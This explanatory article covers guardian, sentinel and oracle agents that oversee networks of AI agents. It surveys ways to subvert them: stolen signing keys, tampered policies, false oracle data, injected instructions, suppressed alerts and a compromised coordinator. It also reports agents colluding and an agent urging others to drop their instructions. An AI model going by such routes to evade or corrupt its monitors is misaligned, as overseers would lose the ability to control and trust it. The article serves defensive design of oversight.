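# Guardians and oracles in networks of AI agents: what happens when one is compromised

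## Guardians and oracles in a network of agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses what to do next and does it with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists the parts of a single agent as a model, a memory, reasoning patterns, tools and guardrails (controls that limit what the agent may do). A multi-agent system joins several agents to work on one problem. A designer can then give each agent a narrow task and only the permissions that task needs, but each agent also depends on messages from the others.

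Sometimes one company runs all the agents in a network. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes a more open network, where agents from different organisations discover, hire, pay and remove one another without having established trust beforehand. In both settings, designers add participants with special duties. A guardian checks, approves, blocks or isolates other participants. An oracle supplies facts that the network cannot check for itself, such as a price or the outcome of an event. A guardian may catch an ordinary worker that goes wrong, but the network may have no other safeguard if the guardian itself goes wrong.

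Engineers also call guardians sentinels, verifiers or validators. According to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), the research firm Gartner coined the term "guardian agents" for software that keeps a company's AI agents on task and out of attackers' control. Microsoft has since adopted the name for one of its products, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*. Gartner's analysts warned that without independent safeguards, guardian agents could themselves introduce errors and vulnerabilities.

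### An example network

Suppose a company wants 200 batteries and leaves the purchase to a small network of agents. A planner breaks the request into tasks. A buyer chooses a seller and drafts an order for $2,400, or $12 a battery. A price oracle reports the going price. A guardian compares the order with its rules: the seller must be on an approved list, the total must stay under $10,000, and the unit price may exceed the oracle's figure by no more than 10%. If the order passes, the guardian signs an approval by attaching a code that only the holder of its secret key can compute but anyone can verify. The payment agent sends the money only after verifying the guardian's signature.

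Every participant in the network is a node, whether it is an AI agent, an ordinary program or a machine. A guardian is a node with power over the others. It need not be more intelligent than they are, and may need only a few fixed rules. Another node, the coordinator, sets the guardian's rules and acts on its alerts, for instance by suspending a buyer that keeps drafting orders to unknown sellers.

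*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to networks that check every request, divides access control in much the same way. A policy engine decides on each request using information from various data sources, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and an enforcement point in front of the resource opens or closes the connection. The engine does the guardian's job, the enforcement point corresponds to the payment agent's signature check, and the data sources are oracles. The coordinator has no exact counterpart, because its work falls partly to the policy administrator and partly to the people who write the rules.

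*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hierarchies, where an orchestrator assigns the work, from pipelines, groups of peers, and networks whose connections change during the task. A hierarchy makes it easier to enforce a single policy, but an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can misdirect many agents at once. Groups of peers are more at risk from malicious coalitions and false consensus.

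The word "oracle" has another meaning in AI safety. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) used it for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The restriction is a safety measure for a system that might be dangerously capable. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that such a system would still try to gain influence by manipulating its users through its answers. To prevent this, they proposed one design that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it and another that can transmit only a limited amount of information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still uses the word this way. The price oracle in the battery purchase, by contrast, may be a very simple program. It matters because other programs act on its figure without a person reading it first.

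### What a compromised guardian can do

A node is compromised when an outsider gains control of its decisions. An attacker who has compromised the guardian in the example has at least five options:

- Approve something harmful, such as an $8,000 payment to the attacker's own account.
- Block something legitimate, so that the company cannot pay a seller it owes.
- Stay silent, neither approving nor refusing, and raise no alert when another node misbehaves.
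- Isolate an honest agent, for example by reporting the buyer as hostile so that the coordinator cuts it off.
- Misuse the guardian's own access to orders, account details and internal rules.

People tend to overlook the misuse of a guardian's access because it can happen without the guardian making a wrong decision. A guardian has to see a great deal to judge, and NIST warned that stored monitoring data becomes a target because it can show an attacker how the network fits together. The tool that holds the access rules can also show which accounts are most worth stealing.

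Most of the remaining damage can be classed as a loss of safety or liveness, two terms from distributed computing. A network is safe if it approves nothing wrong, and live if it keeps reaching decisions. A false approval breaks safety, while refusals, silence and the isolation of honest agents mainly threaten liveness. The design in *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) illustrates the difference. Agents find one another through a shared directory and then check a signed statement of what each agent may do. An attacker who tampers with the directory can hide legitimate agents but cannot get an unauthorised one accepted, because the signature check would fail. An attacker who steals the root signing key, however, can issue false statements for any agent under that root.

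When the guardian is unavailable, a fail-open system lets actions proceed and a fail-closed system stops them. The payment agent in the example is fail-closed, so an attacker who crashes the guardian halts all purchases but steals nothing. If it were fail-open, crashing the guardian would help the attacker as much as corrupting it. NIST's architecture is also fail-closed. Its resources cannot connect to each other without permission, so one operational error that takes the policy engine offline could halt a whole enterprise. The guide recommends running copies in several locations, but acknowledges that this reduces the risk without removing it.

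### Where compromise can enter

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) presents a scheme for signing what agents produce. The scheme assumes that the agents, their tools and the network between them may all be malicious. Anyone relying on the scheme must still trust the software that observes and signs the output, the secret key, the registry that admits signers, and the code that verifies the result. Relying on a guardian similarly requires trust in its keys, software, policy and inputs, and in the code that checks its approval.

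The most direct attack is to obtain the guardian's signing key. Anyone who holds it can produce valid approvals without accessing the guardian itself, and the payment agent has no way to detect this. NIST observed that software agents may authenticate with a single access key where a human administrator would also need a second factor.

An attacker who controls a guardian's software does not need to steal its key, because the guardian will sign whatever the altered program decides. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent with a valid certificate that secretly runs a different model from the one it declared. Its signature and certificate are genuine, so it passes every cryptographic check. The paper proposes verifying that the declared model would have produced the output. This is hard when the model's answers vary from run to run, and in a chain of agents the unverified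 output becomes the next agent's input.

Changing a guardian's policy may be the least noticeable way to attack it. If an intruder adds one account to the list of approved sellers, the guardian still works as designed but approves the theft. Anyone who can edit the rules can do this, and NIST noted that an administrator can do similar harm by mistake. It asked for every configuration change to be logged and open to audit. Shared settings increase the risk because, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out, an attacker who gets past one guardrail can get past all those with identical thresholds at the same moment.

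False inputs can mislead a guardian even when its keys, program and rules are intact. If the price oracle wrongly reports $40 a battery, an order at $40 passes the price rule, and its total of $8,000 is still under the limit. A dishonest seller on the approved list then collects more than three times the real price, with a correctly signed approval. The more a contract is worth, the more likely someone is to corrupt its oracle, according to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub. A guardian built from a language model may also follow instructions contained in the text it reads as evidence. NVIDIA's attack testers report in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that social engineering and gradual manipulation routinely defeat prompt-based guardrails and models acting as judges. They recommend fixed controls outside the model.

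The code that checks the guardian's approval belongs to the payment agent, so a review of the guardian can miss it. If a flaw makes that code accept a forged signature, or skip the check under some condition, an attacker can bypass the guardian without learning its keys or leaving anything unusual in its log.

### The Byzantine generals

An obvious response is to install several guardians. Whether that helps depends on how a corrupt one may behave, and a crash is the easiest case to handle. The underlying theory is much older than the tests on networks of language-model agents, which are still fairly scarce. Of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, all with public code or data, 16 tested single agents and six tested groups.

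A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a node may behave arbitrarily, including sending different messages to different nodes. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat", and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. In a network of agents, the commander could be a coordinator that tells its guardians to freeze or release payments.

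Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor and messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who honestly passes on what he received. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warned readers not to trust informal arguments like this one, which are often wrong in this field, and referred them to a rigorous proof of the same result.

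Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false value, so the majority is the true order. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different values, but the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on what they received. They therefore hold the same three values and reach the same result, with retreat as the default if there is no majority.

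The general rule for f traitors among n generals is

n ≥ 3f + 1,

so coping with one traitor takes four generals, two take seven and three take ten. The proof reduces every larger case to the case of three. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each play the parts of f of them. A single traitor among the three would then control only f parts, the method would still work, and three generals would have solved a problem that they cannot solve. Relaxing the goal does not help. Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another face the same limit.

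If the generals sign their orders, however, three generals can cope with one traitor, and the same method works for any number of traitors, although there is nothing to agree on with fewer than two loyal generals. A lieutenant cannot invent a signed order from a loyal commander. If a disloyal commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the loyal lieutenants discover this when they compare orders, then apply the same rule for choosing between them and act together. In a chain of AI agents delegating tasks, verifying every signature took negligible time compared with the calls to the language model, according to runtime measurements in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026).

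The guarantee rests on conditions that a real network may not meet. Loyal generals must keep their keys secret, because an attacker who steals a key can sign messages as that general. The lieutenants must compare the orders they receive. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design in which agents publish signed messages through relay servers, lacks this check, so an attacker with a stolen key can publish conflicting messages to separate sets of relays undetected. The generals must also be able to tell when a message is missing, which in practice requires time limits, a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree.

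Guardians can all agree on the value an oracle reports and still be wrong, because a broken or dishonest oracle can give everyone the same false value. Lamport and colleagues recommended using several separate input devices for any important measurement, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The processors still have to agree on what each device reported before they combine the readings, for instance by taking the median.

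### How many guardians must approve

Many systems count signatures instead of using the generals' exchange of messages. The payment agent recognises n guardians and pays once k of them have approved, a rule engineers call a k-of-n quorum. An attacker therefore needs approvals from k guardians to trigger a payment.

If every honest guardian would refuse a payment, an attacker needs k corrupt guardians to approve it, and k are enough to approve any payment. If every honest guardian would approve a payment but f corrupt guardians refuse or stay silent, n − f approvals arrive. The payment fails when n − f is less than k, so blocking it takes at least n − k + 1 corrupt guardians.

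| Quorum | Corrupt guardians needed to approve anything | Corrupt guardians needed to block everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

The two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of guardians, making false approval harder makes obstruction easier. A company that sends irreversible payments will usually accept a 5 of 7 threshold, since a delayed purchase costs less than a stolen payment. A lower k might be better for guardians that have to approve an emergency shutdown.

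By this count, 2 of 3 survives one corrupt guardian, despite the rule that one traitor requires four generals, because the count treats each payment on its own. Suppose the company has $10,000 left, and two payment agents each hold an order for $8,000. Honest guardian A sees and signs one order, honest guardian B sees and signs the other, and corrupt guardian C signs both. Each order now has two valid approvals, so $16,000 leaves an account that should have paid $8,000.

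To rule this out, any two quorums must share at least one honest guardian. Two groups of k drawn from n share at least 2k − n members, so 2k − n must be at least f + 1. For the honest guardians to form a quorum without the corrupt ones, k must be at most n − f. Together, these conditions again give n ≥ 3f + 1. A quorum of 5 of 7 meets both for f = 2, but 2 of 3 does not meet both even for f = 1. C's double signature proves misconduct, but it can help prevent harm only if somebody compares the two orders before the money moves.

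In all these formulas, f is a number of guardians, but an attacker may need far fewer than f break-ins. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly separate nodes fail together. The cause might be a flaw in software they all run, a rule they all load, or an administrator with access to them all. If one server stores five of the seven keys in a 5 of 7 quorum, an attacker who breaks into that server can approve any payment.

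## Sentinel Agents: monitors that report to a coordinator

In the battery purchase, one guardian both judges an order and signs the approval. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) assigns detection and decision to different nodes. Sentinel agents monitor the messages that other agents exchange and raise alerts, and a coordinator decides how to respond. The November 2026 version of the design is meant for agents from different vendors in one shared conversation. Every participant can read what the others post, so agents can build on each other's work, but one false claim or malicious instruction can also reach all of them.

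Gosmar and Dahl reject the alternative of having each agent run its own checks, because vendors would duplicate the work and do it unevenly, and because a single agent has access only to its own part of the conversation. Two agents that conspire may each look harmless to everyone they deal with.

After an alert, the coordinator can change the sentinels' rules and alert thresholds, revoke an agent's access, or quarantine the agent by cutting it off from the others while it is still running.

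Gosmar and Dahl built a small prototype that plans a trip to New York. In their published log, a vendor agent urges the other agents to drop their instructions and book a non-refundable ticket. The sentinel raises an alert about ten seconds later, and the coordinator quarantines the vendor fourteen seconds after the original message. By then the vendor has posted twice more, once with contact details for payment. After the quarantine, the coordinator's relay silently discards whatever the vendor sends.

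### Where a sentinel sits

Gosmar and Dahl describe four placements for a sentinel and compare them mainly on speed and coverage. The placement also determines how much the network loses when a sentinel fails.

A sidecar runs on the same host as a single agent and intercepts everything that agent sends and receives. In the battery network, a sidecar next to the buyer could remove bank details from outgoing messages. If the sidecar crashes, the buyer loses its connection if the sidecar fails closed, or carries on unfiltered if it fails open. The other agents remain protected. An attacker who controls the sidecar can read the buyer's messages before any redaction and can alter or block them. The damage stays with one agent unless the sidecars share a flaw. An intruder who takes over the buyer's machine may also gain control of the sidecar, because both run on the same host.

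A proxy handles every message that enters or leaves the shared conversation. This makes it the easiest place to enforce one policy and keep one log, but Gosmar and Dahl warn that it can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. When a fail-closed proxy goes down, all the agents lose contact with one another. A compromised proxy is worse, because the attacker can read, drop or rewrite any message in the network. If the agents signed their messages, they could detect rewritten ones, but signatures wouldn't reveal that the attacker had read or dropped a message.

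A continuous listener receives a copy of every message, which gives it the widest view of the network. Because it is outside the delivery path, it adds no delay but cannot stop a message before delivery. If it crashes, the conversation continues without alerts, and people may assume that nothing is wrong. In the prototype nothing monitors the sentinels, so a crash could go unnoticed. A compromised listener can suppress alerts, invent them, and copy the whole conversation to an outsider. It cannot block anyone directly, but it can send false alerts that cause a coordinator to block them if the coordinator acts on those alerts.

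The hybrid placement combines these, with a proxy at the entrance, sidecars on sensitive agents and listeners across the whole network. If one sentinel fails, another may still catch the attack, and this is more likely when the sentinels differ from one another. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the workers can inherit the same biases, and that several supervisors may fail together. It calls for varied signals, more than one path of observation, and separate authority for each supervisory role. Gosmar and Dahl's hybrid can provide several paths of observation, but all its sentinels get their rules from one coordinator.

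### A test on 1,000 messages

To measure how well a sentinel detects attacks, Gosmar and Dahl ran a continuous listener on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. One language model, Grok 4.7, wrote the messages and two others served as detectors, so neither detector judged its own text. The attacks included malicious instructions, attempts to extract data, false statements, misuse of tools and impersonation. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately hard to tell from attacks, such as authorised data exports and messages that quoted an attack in order to discuss it. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages as attacks or harmless, and their labels matched the intended ones on 98 and 99 messages.

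The sentinel had three detectors. The first was rule-based and checked messages for four fixed text patterns. The second checked behaviour, looking for bursts of messages, repeated probing and sudden changes in message length. The third was a language model that gave each message a risk score between 0 and 1 for each type of attack and raised an alert when a score reached a preset threshold. Gosmar and Dahl tried two fairly small models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, on a laptop.

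A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Gemma 4 caught 419 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 0.838, and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 0.114. The rules alone had a recall of only 0.260 and flagged 50 harmless messages. They caught 130 of the 180 attacks classed as easy and none of the rest. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, because an attack's difficulty largely depended on whether it contained the phrases the rules look for.

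Gemma 4 caught every attempt to extract data but only 68 of 100 attacks involving false or invented facts. It was also poor at categorizing the attacks it caught, and put only 8 of the 50 impersonation attacks in the right category. This matters if the coordinator chooses its response by category. If an attacker is using a stolen identity, the account's rightful owner needs new credentials, which quarantining the owner would not provide.

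The rules and the behavioural check each took well under a millisecond per message, while Gemma 4 averaged 9.47 seconds and Qwen3 averaged 5.60. Checking 10,000 messages one after another with Gemma 4 would take about 26 hours. Better hardware would shorten this, but on the laptop the model was too slow to check each message before delivery. An alert could therefore come several seconds after an irreversible payment, too late to stop it.

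#### Thresholds

Qwen3 looked much weaker than Gemma 4 at first, with a recall of 0.434 and a false-positive rate of 0.022. Most of the gap came from the thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl chose the best thresholds for each model on half of the messages and tested them on the other half. For Qwen3, they lowered the thresholds to 60% of their original values. Its recall on the test half rose from 0.397 to 0.689, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.016 to 0.041. Gemma 4's recall rose less, from 0.850 to 0.895, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.098 to 0.139.

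Based on the same figures, an intruder who quietly changed the policy to restore Qwen3's original thresholds would let through 78 more of the 267 attacks in the test half.

#### Combining the detectors

Gosmar and Dahl also compared ways of combining the detectors' outputs into one verdict. Under OR, any one detector can flag a message. Under AND, the rules and the language model must both flag it. Majority voting requires two of the three detectors to flag it. In a cascade, two especially precise rules can raise an alert by themselves, and the language model decides all other cases.

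| How the verdict is reached | Gemma 4: attacks caught (of 500) | Gemma 4: harmless messages flagged (of 500) | Qwen3: attacks caught (of 500) | Qwen3: harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| OR | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| AND | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Majority | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

Adding the other detectors to Gemma 4 with an OR rule caught no more attacks and raised 27 more false alarms. Adding them to the more cautious Qwen3 caught 59 more attacks and raised 47 more false alarms. The cascade did as well as Gemma 4 alone while sending 89 fewer messages, out of 1,000, to the model.

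These methods are quorums for raising an alert, so the arithmetic for corrupt guardians also applies to them. Under OR, an attacker who controls one detector can invent alerts but can't block those from the other detectors. Under AND, the same attacker can block every alert. A majority vote among three detectors should prevent one corrupt detector from doing either, but only if the two honest ones usually agree. Here they seldom did, because the rules and the behavioural check missed most of what Gemma 4 caught. Majority voting therefore lost more than half of Gemma 4's detections even when no detector was corrupt.

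Almost all the test conversations had only one message, so the behavioural check had little to analyse. Gosmar and Dahl therefore tested that check and the rules, without the language model, on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. The behavioural check caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones, including every case of repeated probing. It also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone asked the same thing several times.

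The experiment did not test whether sentinels can detect collusion between agents, though this ability is one of the main arguments for having them. It also did not test what happens when an attacker compromises the sentinel itself. A guardian built on a language model can be misled by what it reads because, as Wibowo and Polyzos note, it inherits the weaknesses of the agents it monitors.

### When attacks are rare

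Half the messages in the experiment were attacks. In a working network the share would normally be far smaller, which changes what an alert is worth. Suppose the agents exchange 10,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks, and the sentinel uses Gemma 4 with its original thresholds:

- It catches 10 × 0.838, or about 8 attacks.
- It flags 9,990 × 0.114, or about 1,139 harmless messages.

Of roughly 1,147 alerts, then, about 8 are real, or one in 137. In general, if p is the share of messages that are attacks, r the recall and q the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

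rp / (rp + q(1 − p)).

With p at one half, as in the experiment, this means that 88% of alerts are real. With p at one in a thousand, only 0.7% are. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, harmless messages outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so false alerts far outnumber real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008, roughly 1/136 of the measured rate.

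Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that it limits intrusion detection systems. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

The estimate of 1,139 false alarms may be too high, because Gosmar and Dahl made their harmless messages hard to classify. Ordinary traffic should contain fewer messages that quote attacks. But even a false-positive rate ten times lower would leave about 114 false alarms for 8 real ones.

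Having people review all 1,147 alerts would take about 38 hours at two minutes each. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that reviewers under such a load tend to trust the automated output too much, tire from making repeated decisions, and start approving by reflex. The report recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer, and slowing or pausing agents when alerts exceed it. It also suggests adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

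#### Automatic quarantine

The alternative is to let the coordinator act by itself, for example by quarantining the sender after every alert. A harmless message has a 0.886 chance of passing the sentinel without an alert. If errors on different messages are independent, an honest agent has about a 30% chance (0.886¹⁰) of sending ten messages without being quarantined, and about a 9% chance of sending twenty. In the battery network, this safety measure would soon destroy liveness, because the coordinator would cut off the planner or the buyer and purchases would stop without any attack.

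An attacker might try to get honest agents quarantined. These agents sometimes have to repeat suspicious text, for instance to report it, and the sentinel may flag the report. If agents can post under one another's names, an attacker can also get an honest agent quarantined for a message it never sent.

The prototype's coordinator is more selective and quarantines agents only for problems it classes as severe. Those problems still include bursts of messages and one text pattern that Gosmar and Dahl left out of their cascade, where only the more precise rules can raise an alert alone. A rule considered too unreliable for the cascade can therefore still cause an agent to be quarantined.

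A coordinator can reduce the damage by choosing a response that is easy to undo. It could hold a suspicious payment for a second check and leave the buyer connected. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which automated policy handles reversible, low-risk actions and humans review those that are irreversible or have a large impact. In the example, most of the 1,139 false alarms would then cause only a delay, and people would see only the alerts about money that was about to leave the company.

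### Looking for errors that spread

In Gosmar and Dahl's experiment, messages were judged mostly one at a time. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, instead study how errors spread between agents. Their system applies to groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds, and it represents the discussion as a graph. Each point is one agent in one round, with a numerical summary of its answer, and each line connects an agent to one whose answer it received from the previous round.

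A neural network compresses this graph and tries to reconstruct it. It learns from the earlier rounds and needs no labelled examples of attacks. Ordinary answers and connections are easy to reconstruct, so a large error suggests an agent is behaving unusually. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest anomaly score before the next round and trains further on what remains. In one example with four agents, it removed a malicious agent after the first round and a mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two then agreed on the right answer.

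Zhou and colleagues mainly tested groups of four agents, using models that are now old. When they made one agent hostile in a test of competition mathematics with GPT-4o, plain debate got 45.2% of the questions right and GUARDIAN got 72.1%. DyLAN, an existing method that selects its team of agents as it runs, got 70.3%, so it achieved most of the same gain over plain debate. GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN was larger with the weaker GPT-3.5, at 52.2% against 43.6%.

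Removing an agent is a kind of quarantine, and here too the system sometimes picks the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues recorded whether each removed agent had been at fault, giving more weight to early rounds. Detection rates ranged from 66.92% to 94.74%, depending on the type of fault and the questions. At the low end, about a third of the weighted removals were mistakes. A debate among four agents can usually tolerate losing one opinion this way, but the battery network has only one buyer, so removing it by mistake would leave none.

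Larger groups do not clearly make the method safer. In tests where agents spread their own errors without an attacker, GUARDIAN's accuracy on mathematics with GPT-3.5 fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, though it was still ahead of plain debate, at 37.2%. A method that looks for the unusual agent may also struggle when most agents are corrupt, but in the tests where Zhou and colleagues corrupted agents directly, they corrupted only one.

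The system in *TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids wrongful removals because its monitors only raise alerts; automatic isolation is left for future work. It has a monitor for each of 20 kinds of risk: eight in single agents, six in the messages between agents, and six in the network as a whole. All 20 share one store of alerts and rely on a central judging mechanism built on a language model. An attacker who corrupts the store or the judge could affect every monitor at once, a possible common-cause failure that makes the system less redundant than 20 independent monitors would be.

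Wang and colleagues used the same judging mechanism to test 300 automatically generated networks. On average, the networks passed 7.1% of all the tests and 1.3% of those for system-wide risks. These results suggest that networks without special protection are easy to attack, but they are little evidence of how many attacks the monitors would catch in live use. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge's accuracy needs systematic study.

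### The coordinator as a target

An attacker who compromises one sentinel can hide or invent alerts about the agents it monitors. An attacker who compromises the coordinator can ignore the alerts from every sentinel, weaken all their thresholds at once, quarantine honest agents and release hostile ones, even if no sentinel is compromised. In a hybrid network with dozens of sentinels and one coordinator, the coordinator is clearly the better target.

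Experiments on other networks give some idea of the difference. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents that debated a question while an orchestrator assigned the work and wrote the final answer. Three colluding agents turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 28.30% of questions, and a compromised orchestrator did so on 100%. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figure for three colluding agents fell to 3.28%.

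The 100% is unsurprising, because the orchestrator could discard the debate and return the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues included it partly as a baseline for direct control. Gosmar and Dahl's coordinator does not write the agents' answers, so an attacker would have to act through its rules and quarantines. The comparison still shows why protecting the agents is not enough when one node has final authority over all of them.

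*Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) also varied the position of the compromised agent, and measured how often a group carried out harmful requests. In a hierarchy, where several analysts report to a synthesizer that combines their work, the rate was 19.50% with no compromise and 52.83% with a compromised synthesizer. Compromising a single analyst raised it much less. In a chain of agents, however, compromising the agent that solved the task did more damage than compromising any other, including the verifier. A node's value to an attacker depends on what the rest of the network lets it decide, so a checking role alone does not make it the best target.

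Gosmar and Dahl's design has no defence against a hostile coordinator, and it also assumes that the sentinels are honest. *MAS-Shield* (2025) assumes that an attacker controls some of the auditors, its name for guardians, and that they work with corrupt agents to hide harmful outputs. The system picks its first-line auditors at random, so the attacker cannot know in advance which ones will check a given output. It also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors, the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem. Applying that limit to coordinators would mean running at least four to withstand one hostile coordinator, and waiting for them to agree before each quarantine.

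### Who may set or clear a quarantine

A quarantine is of little use if the quarantined agent can lift it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) is a draft standard that addresses this problem. Agents report their condition to a status server, which passes the reports on to dashboards, coordinators and other programs. The server also accepts reports about an agent from other nodes. The record includes the agent's standing, which may be normal, sandboxed (running with reduced permissions), under review, in violation of policy, or quarantined.

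The protocol ranks those who may change this standing, from highest to lowest authority: operators (people or programs acting for them), guardrails, and the agent itself. Only a node of the same or higher rank may clear a restriction that a guardrail or an operator has set. Sentinels report as guardrails, and the coordinator reports as an operator. Usually, a sentinel puts a suspicious agent under review, and the coordinator then quarantines it, reduces its permissions or returns it to normal.

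In the battery network, a compromised buyer could not declare itself healthy and return to work, and a compromised sentinel could not release a buyer that the coordinator had quarantined. The sentinel could still impose a harmful quarantine, because the protocol also lets guardrails quarantine agents directly. An agent can also clear a restriction set by another of equal rank, so a compromised sentinel could lift a restriction that an honest sentinel had imposed, until the coordinator stepped in.

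The draft also covers sentinels that crash. Each sentinel sends regular signals, and the server marks it unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a signal, or 25 seconds if it reports every ten. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the coordinator then respond, for example by sandboxing the agents that the missing sentinel monitored. This is close to failing closed, so crashing one sentinel can restrict every agent it monitors. A sentinel under an attacker's control can keep sending normal signals, and the draft acknowledges that no liveness check alone can expose a compromised agent.

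These limits don't apply to the coordinator. It has operator rank, so an attacker who takes it over can quarantine or release any agent, and only another operator can reverse the decision. The status server also needs protection, because it applies the ranking and reports which agents are in quarantine to the rest of the network. It records which credential was used for each change, which should help people undo the damage once they notice it. But version 0.1 of the protocol leaves the rules for issuing, limiting, replacing and revoking those credentials, including the coordinator's, up to each deployment.

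## Guardian agents inside companies, and the CrowdStrike failure

Gosmar and Dahl's sentinels are a prototype, but software companies have begun to offer guardians as products. On October 19, 2026, Microsoft announced Guardian Agents, which monitor and restrict the other AI agents in a customer's company. They extend a security system Microsoft introduced in July. Microsoft's product page, *Project Perception*, describes red agents that probe a company's systems for weaknesses as an attacker would, blue agents that investigate threats, and green agents that make repairs. The blue and green agents act as the guardians, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.

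Microsoft wants companies to treat AI agents as insiders, like employees who have access to important systems and may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, wrote that companies cannot trust any frontier model because training rewards results and largely ignores an organisation's norms. She added that agents may collude even without an outside attacker.

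In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026), Nadim Abdo, a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote, "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." He argued that the controls over a model's access and actions must sit outside the model, where it cannot bypass or tamper with them. TechRadar quotes the passage.

### What the guardians watch and change

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) gives the fullest account of the tools. One tool, Dynamic Agent Risk, continuously assesses how risky each agent is, using signals from accounts, data, devices, cloud services, networks and the agent's own activity. The assessment covers what the agent can reach, how much harm it could do, and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or the company intended.

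Another tool, Dynamic Conditional Access, can take away an agent's permissions step by step as the risk rises. It can make the agent's access to data read-only, reduce the data and network connections the agent can reach, end temporary access early, or hold an action until a verified person approves it. At the highest levels of risk, it can isolate or stop the agent.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims. It reads a document with suspicious instructions and then attempts something unrelated to its task. The system could remove its permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. In the battery network, a buyer that read a poisoned catalogue might lose permission to draft orders but still be able to look up prices.

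Microsoft also plans to give each agent an identity separate from that of the employee it works for, with permissions that expire when the task ends. An agent cannot gain authority that the employee doesn't have, and restricting the agent does not affect the employee's access.

According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), people set the security policies and the conditions for approval. Within those policies, a guardian can investigate why an agent's risk changed and recommend or apply a restriction. Microsoft says it already has hundreds of thousands of agents in its own operations. Staff could not review every alert at that scale, so many restrictions would presumably take effect before anyone looked at them.

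It is too early to judge how well this works. *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft gave no release date for the new controls. It cites a GeekWire report that they were in private preview, with wider availability planned for Microsoft's Ignite conference in November.

### What protects the guardians

Microsoft's guardians are supposed to check every action of every agent before it happens. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that "trusted" AI agents carry serious security and safety implications* responded by asking who oversees the guardians.

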